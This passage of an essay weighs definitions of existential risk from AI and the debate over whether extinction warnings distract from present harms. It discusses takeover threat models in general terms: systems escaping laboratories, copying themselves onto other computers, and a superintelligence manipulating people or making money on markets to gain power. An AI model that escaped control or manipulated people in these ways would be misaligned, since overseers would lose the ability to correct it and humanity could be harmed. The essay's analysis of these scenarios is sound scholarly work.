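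Defining existential risk from AI as only the risk from ungoverned deployment could lead to bad decisions. Suppose the total risk is 10%, of which 3 percentage points come from ungoverned deployment and 7 from systems that escape from laboratories. A government can afford either to license the use of AI in hospitals and banks, which removes 2 points, or to improve security at laboratories, which removes 4. Improving security would reduce the total risk by twice as much, but an official who used this definition would conclude that licensing cuts existential risk from 3% to 1% and that laboratory security has no effect on it.

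The definition loses even more breadth if people drop "from AI" and define existential risk in general as ungoverned scale. "Ungoverned scale" might stretch to cover nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions, but it can't cover an asteroid.

Naming a cause can also make a definition circular. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI threatens humanity only when combined with human failings such as recklessness, so people should work on those failings and need not devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues offer a possible counterexample, in which unconnected researchers each behave responsibly but their results combine into something dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing.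 But by that standard every harm from technology is due to human failings, so the advice to reduce them is "trivially true" and gives no guidance.

If a definition of existential risk names ungoverned scale as the cause, its defenders can explain away any counterexample. When a laboratory with strict security and government inspectors loses control of a system, they can say its governance must have been inadequate. To prevent this, people would have to set the standard for adequate governance beforehand. For example, a country might count as governed if its regulator can withdraw any widely used model within 24 hours and every hospital can work for a week without AI. If a country that met this standard suffered a catastrophe anyway, the catastrophe would fall outside the definition, and people could see what the definition had missed.

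However, a specific standard for adequate institutions has to depend on what the AI can do. Twenty-four hours is enough time to withdraw a biased chatbot but too long for a system that can copy itself onto other computers within an hour. Swoboda and colleagues similarly note that working out which human failings matter may require studying the takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

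Governance can also be the problem. If one authority licensed every model, monitored every large computer and could shut down any system, AI would be tightly governed. But if that authority answered to nobody and used AI to stay in power, it would be a worldwide dictatorship, perhaps a permanent one.

A defender could reply that adequate institutions must be able to correct the government's mistakes as well as a company's. This reply is sensible and fits the idea that governance means noticing, limiting and correcting harm. But it makes "ungoverned" misleading, because such a world has control over AI but lacks courts, elections and a free press. Someone who took the word literally might support the concentration of power that makes a dictatorship possible.

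### Three definitions, four cases

The table applies three definitions to the four imagined cases. The cause-neutral definition covers any event that destroys most of the expected value of humanity's future. The capability-based definition covers the same loss only when it is caused by what highly capable AI can do. The scale-based definition is the disputed one. Its phrase "irreversible harm to civilisation" here means an equally large loss, to keep the comparison fair.

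| Case | Cause-neutral | Capability-based | Scale-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeover | Yes, if little of value follows | Yes, on the same condition | Not if the system escaped before wide deployment |
| Slow transfer | Yes, if recovery is very unlikely | Yes, if AI replaced people because it outperformed them | Yes, if nobody could correct the process in time |
| Worldwide dictatorship | Yes, if escape is very unlikely | Yes, if capable AI keeps the regime in power | Only if "ungoverned" includes rulers whom nobody can correct |
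| Month-long failure | No, if the economy recovers | No | No, although the cause fits |

The definitions differ most on abrupt takeover. Under the scale-based definition, an unreleased system could kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe. A defender might say that this could never happen, because a system can seize power only in a world that already runs on AI. Along these lines, Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for energy, chips and cables, and could do without people only after they had automated mining, shipping, power stations and factories. Each step would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. The dispute is about what a very capable machine could do with few connections to the world, and a definition that rules out one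 answer doesn't help resolve it.

All three definitions can count the slow transfer as an existential risk, but the capability-based definition does so only if companies and governments hand over decisions because AI makes better ones. If they handed decisions to mediocre systems just to save money, and could never take them back, only the other two definitions would apply. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for the risk of extinction. They would exclude the slow transfer, whatever its cause, because people survive it.

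For the dictatorship, it matters who has the AI. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in", the AI that keeps the regime in power might have only a few dozen users, who control it completely. This is a case of high capability and narrow deployment. It easily fits the cause-neutral and capability-based definitions. It is hard to fit under the scale-based definition, even if an unaccountable ruler counts as a failure of governance, because the AI need not be widely used. If the regime relied on ordinary police and informers instead, the takeover would still be an existential catastrophe under the cause-neutral definition, but not one from AI.

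The month-long failure fits the causal half of the disputed definition better than any other case, because the model is in use almost everywhere and no institution can limit the damage. The definition excludes it only because it also requires irreversible harm. Anyone who shortens the definition to "the existential risk is ungoverned scale" drops that requirement, and will tend to call a severe but reversible failure an existential catastrophe.

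### Whether talk of superintelligence crowds out present harms

Some people want to redefine existential risk because they think warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Richards and colleagues, three university researchers and a Google vice president, make this argument. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. Extinction is so terrible that it can seem to outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. They conclude that treating extinction risk as a global priority would take resources from problems such as surveillance, biased decisions and job losses.

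They think the effect runs in only one direction, because work on present harms does not make it harder to prevent extinction. They also expect some rules to reduce one risk while worsening others. For example, restricting the open release of models might help prevent a system from escaping human control, but it could make models less transparent and help monopolies. They want research on existential risk to continue, but to rank below problems they consider more pressing.

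*Big bang, low bar* recounts that an editorial in *Nature* went further, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday". El Louadi argues that the idea of existential risk serves the largest AI companies, which can present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so avoid antitrust and privacy rules. He bases part of his case on AI having shown no sign of improving itself by November 2025, evidence that is now out of date. His claim about who benefits doesn't depend on that evidence, but it also doesn't show that the warnings are false, since a company can benefit from a true one.

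Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into steps and found little evidence for most of them. The success of ChatGPT would explain both the spread of extinction warnings and the simultaneous growth of investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to \$25.2 billion. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, but this example became less convincing when the state adopted a law on catastrophic risk a year later. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-off. Both sides of the debate have interests in it. Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

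The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

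The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If attention were fixed, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in ratings of that concern compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
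| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, although only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The one decrease, of 0.42, matches the distraction argument's prediction but narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger, but participants in that study rated every statement instead of just one, so they were unlikely to forget about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

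These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or unemployment, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. A person can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a parliament with time for ten bills on AI has to choose between them, even if every member would give the same ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A better way to test that claim would be to have officials divide a fixed budget, or to track grants and legislation for several years.

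Present harms may also go unaddressed for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. *Brainrot* (2026), which is about addiction to AI and the loss of skills, suggests that companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers, that affect their profits or that are easy to identify. These explanations still need testing. If they are right, ending talk of extinction would not by itself get anyone to study the loss of skills.

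Even if attention to extreme risks were shown to distract from immediate harms, that would not justify a new definition. A hospital that spent too much on a rare disease should change its budget, not redefine the disease. How far to favour immediate harms depends partly on how likely the extreme ones are. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), if the arguments that AI will seek power are weak, then present harms from AI, and problems such as poverty and climate change, deserve relatively more attention.

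### Disputes about words and disputes about the world

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure what people really disagree about when they argue about AI. They used language models to analyse almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many leading AI researchers and executives, and to break each guest's argument into definitions, present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

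In the debate about existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts, 11% about values, and only 4% about definitions.

For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would leave time to add safeguards at each stage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and a better definition of existential risk would not bring them closer to agreement.

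Definitions matter more in the debate over whether AI can replace human companionship, where they made up about 10% of root disagreements because people differ over what counts as a genuine relationship. That sample was much smaller, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that the method can detect disagreements about definitions.

The analysis may still miss many disagreements over what "existential risk" means. The models first discarded pairs of conclusions that one person could consistently hold, which removed 18% of the pairs on existential risk. This step could have removed pairs from guests who agreed about the world but used the term differently. The evidence also comes from a single podcast. Human reviewers accepted nearly all of a sample of the arguments the models extracted, but they did not check how the models classified disagreements.

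The analysis depends on what "existential risk" means. One guest, Sergey Levine, said current risks come more from misuse and unreliable systems than from systems being too capable. The study classed this as optimism about existential risk and pessimism about safety. Someone who used the disputed definition and thought such failures could become irreversible might have classed it as pessimism about both.

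In another case, the models labeled a disagreement between two guests about the source of existential risk "presuppositional", which implies that the guests merely started from different assumptions. Koçak and colleagues reclassified it as causal, which seems right. The disputed definition needs the same correction because it includes a claim about the source of the danger in the meaning of a term.

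People who disagree about the definition can check whether they are only arguing about a word by avoiding the term "existential risk". They may still disagree about a causal claim, such as that wide use of mediocre AI could ruin civilisation forever, or about a forecast, such as that nobody will build superintelligence this century. They may also disagree about a question of value, such as whether people who live comfortably under the control of machines have lost most of what matters. If they agree about all of this and differ only over whether to call a month without electricity "existential", their disagreement is about the word.
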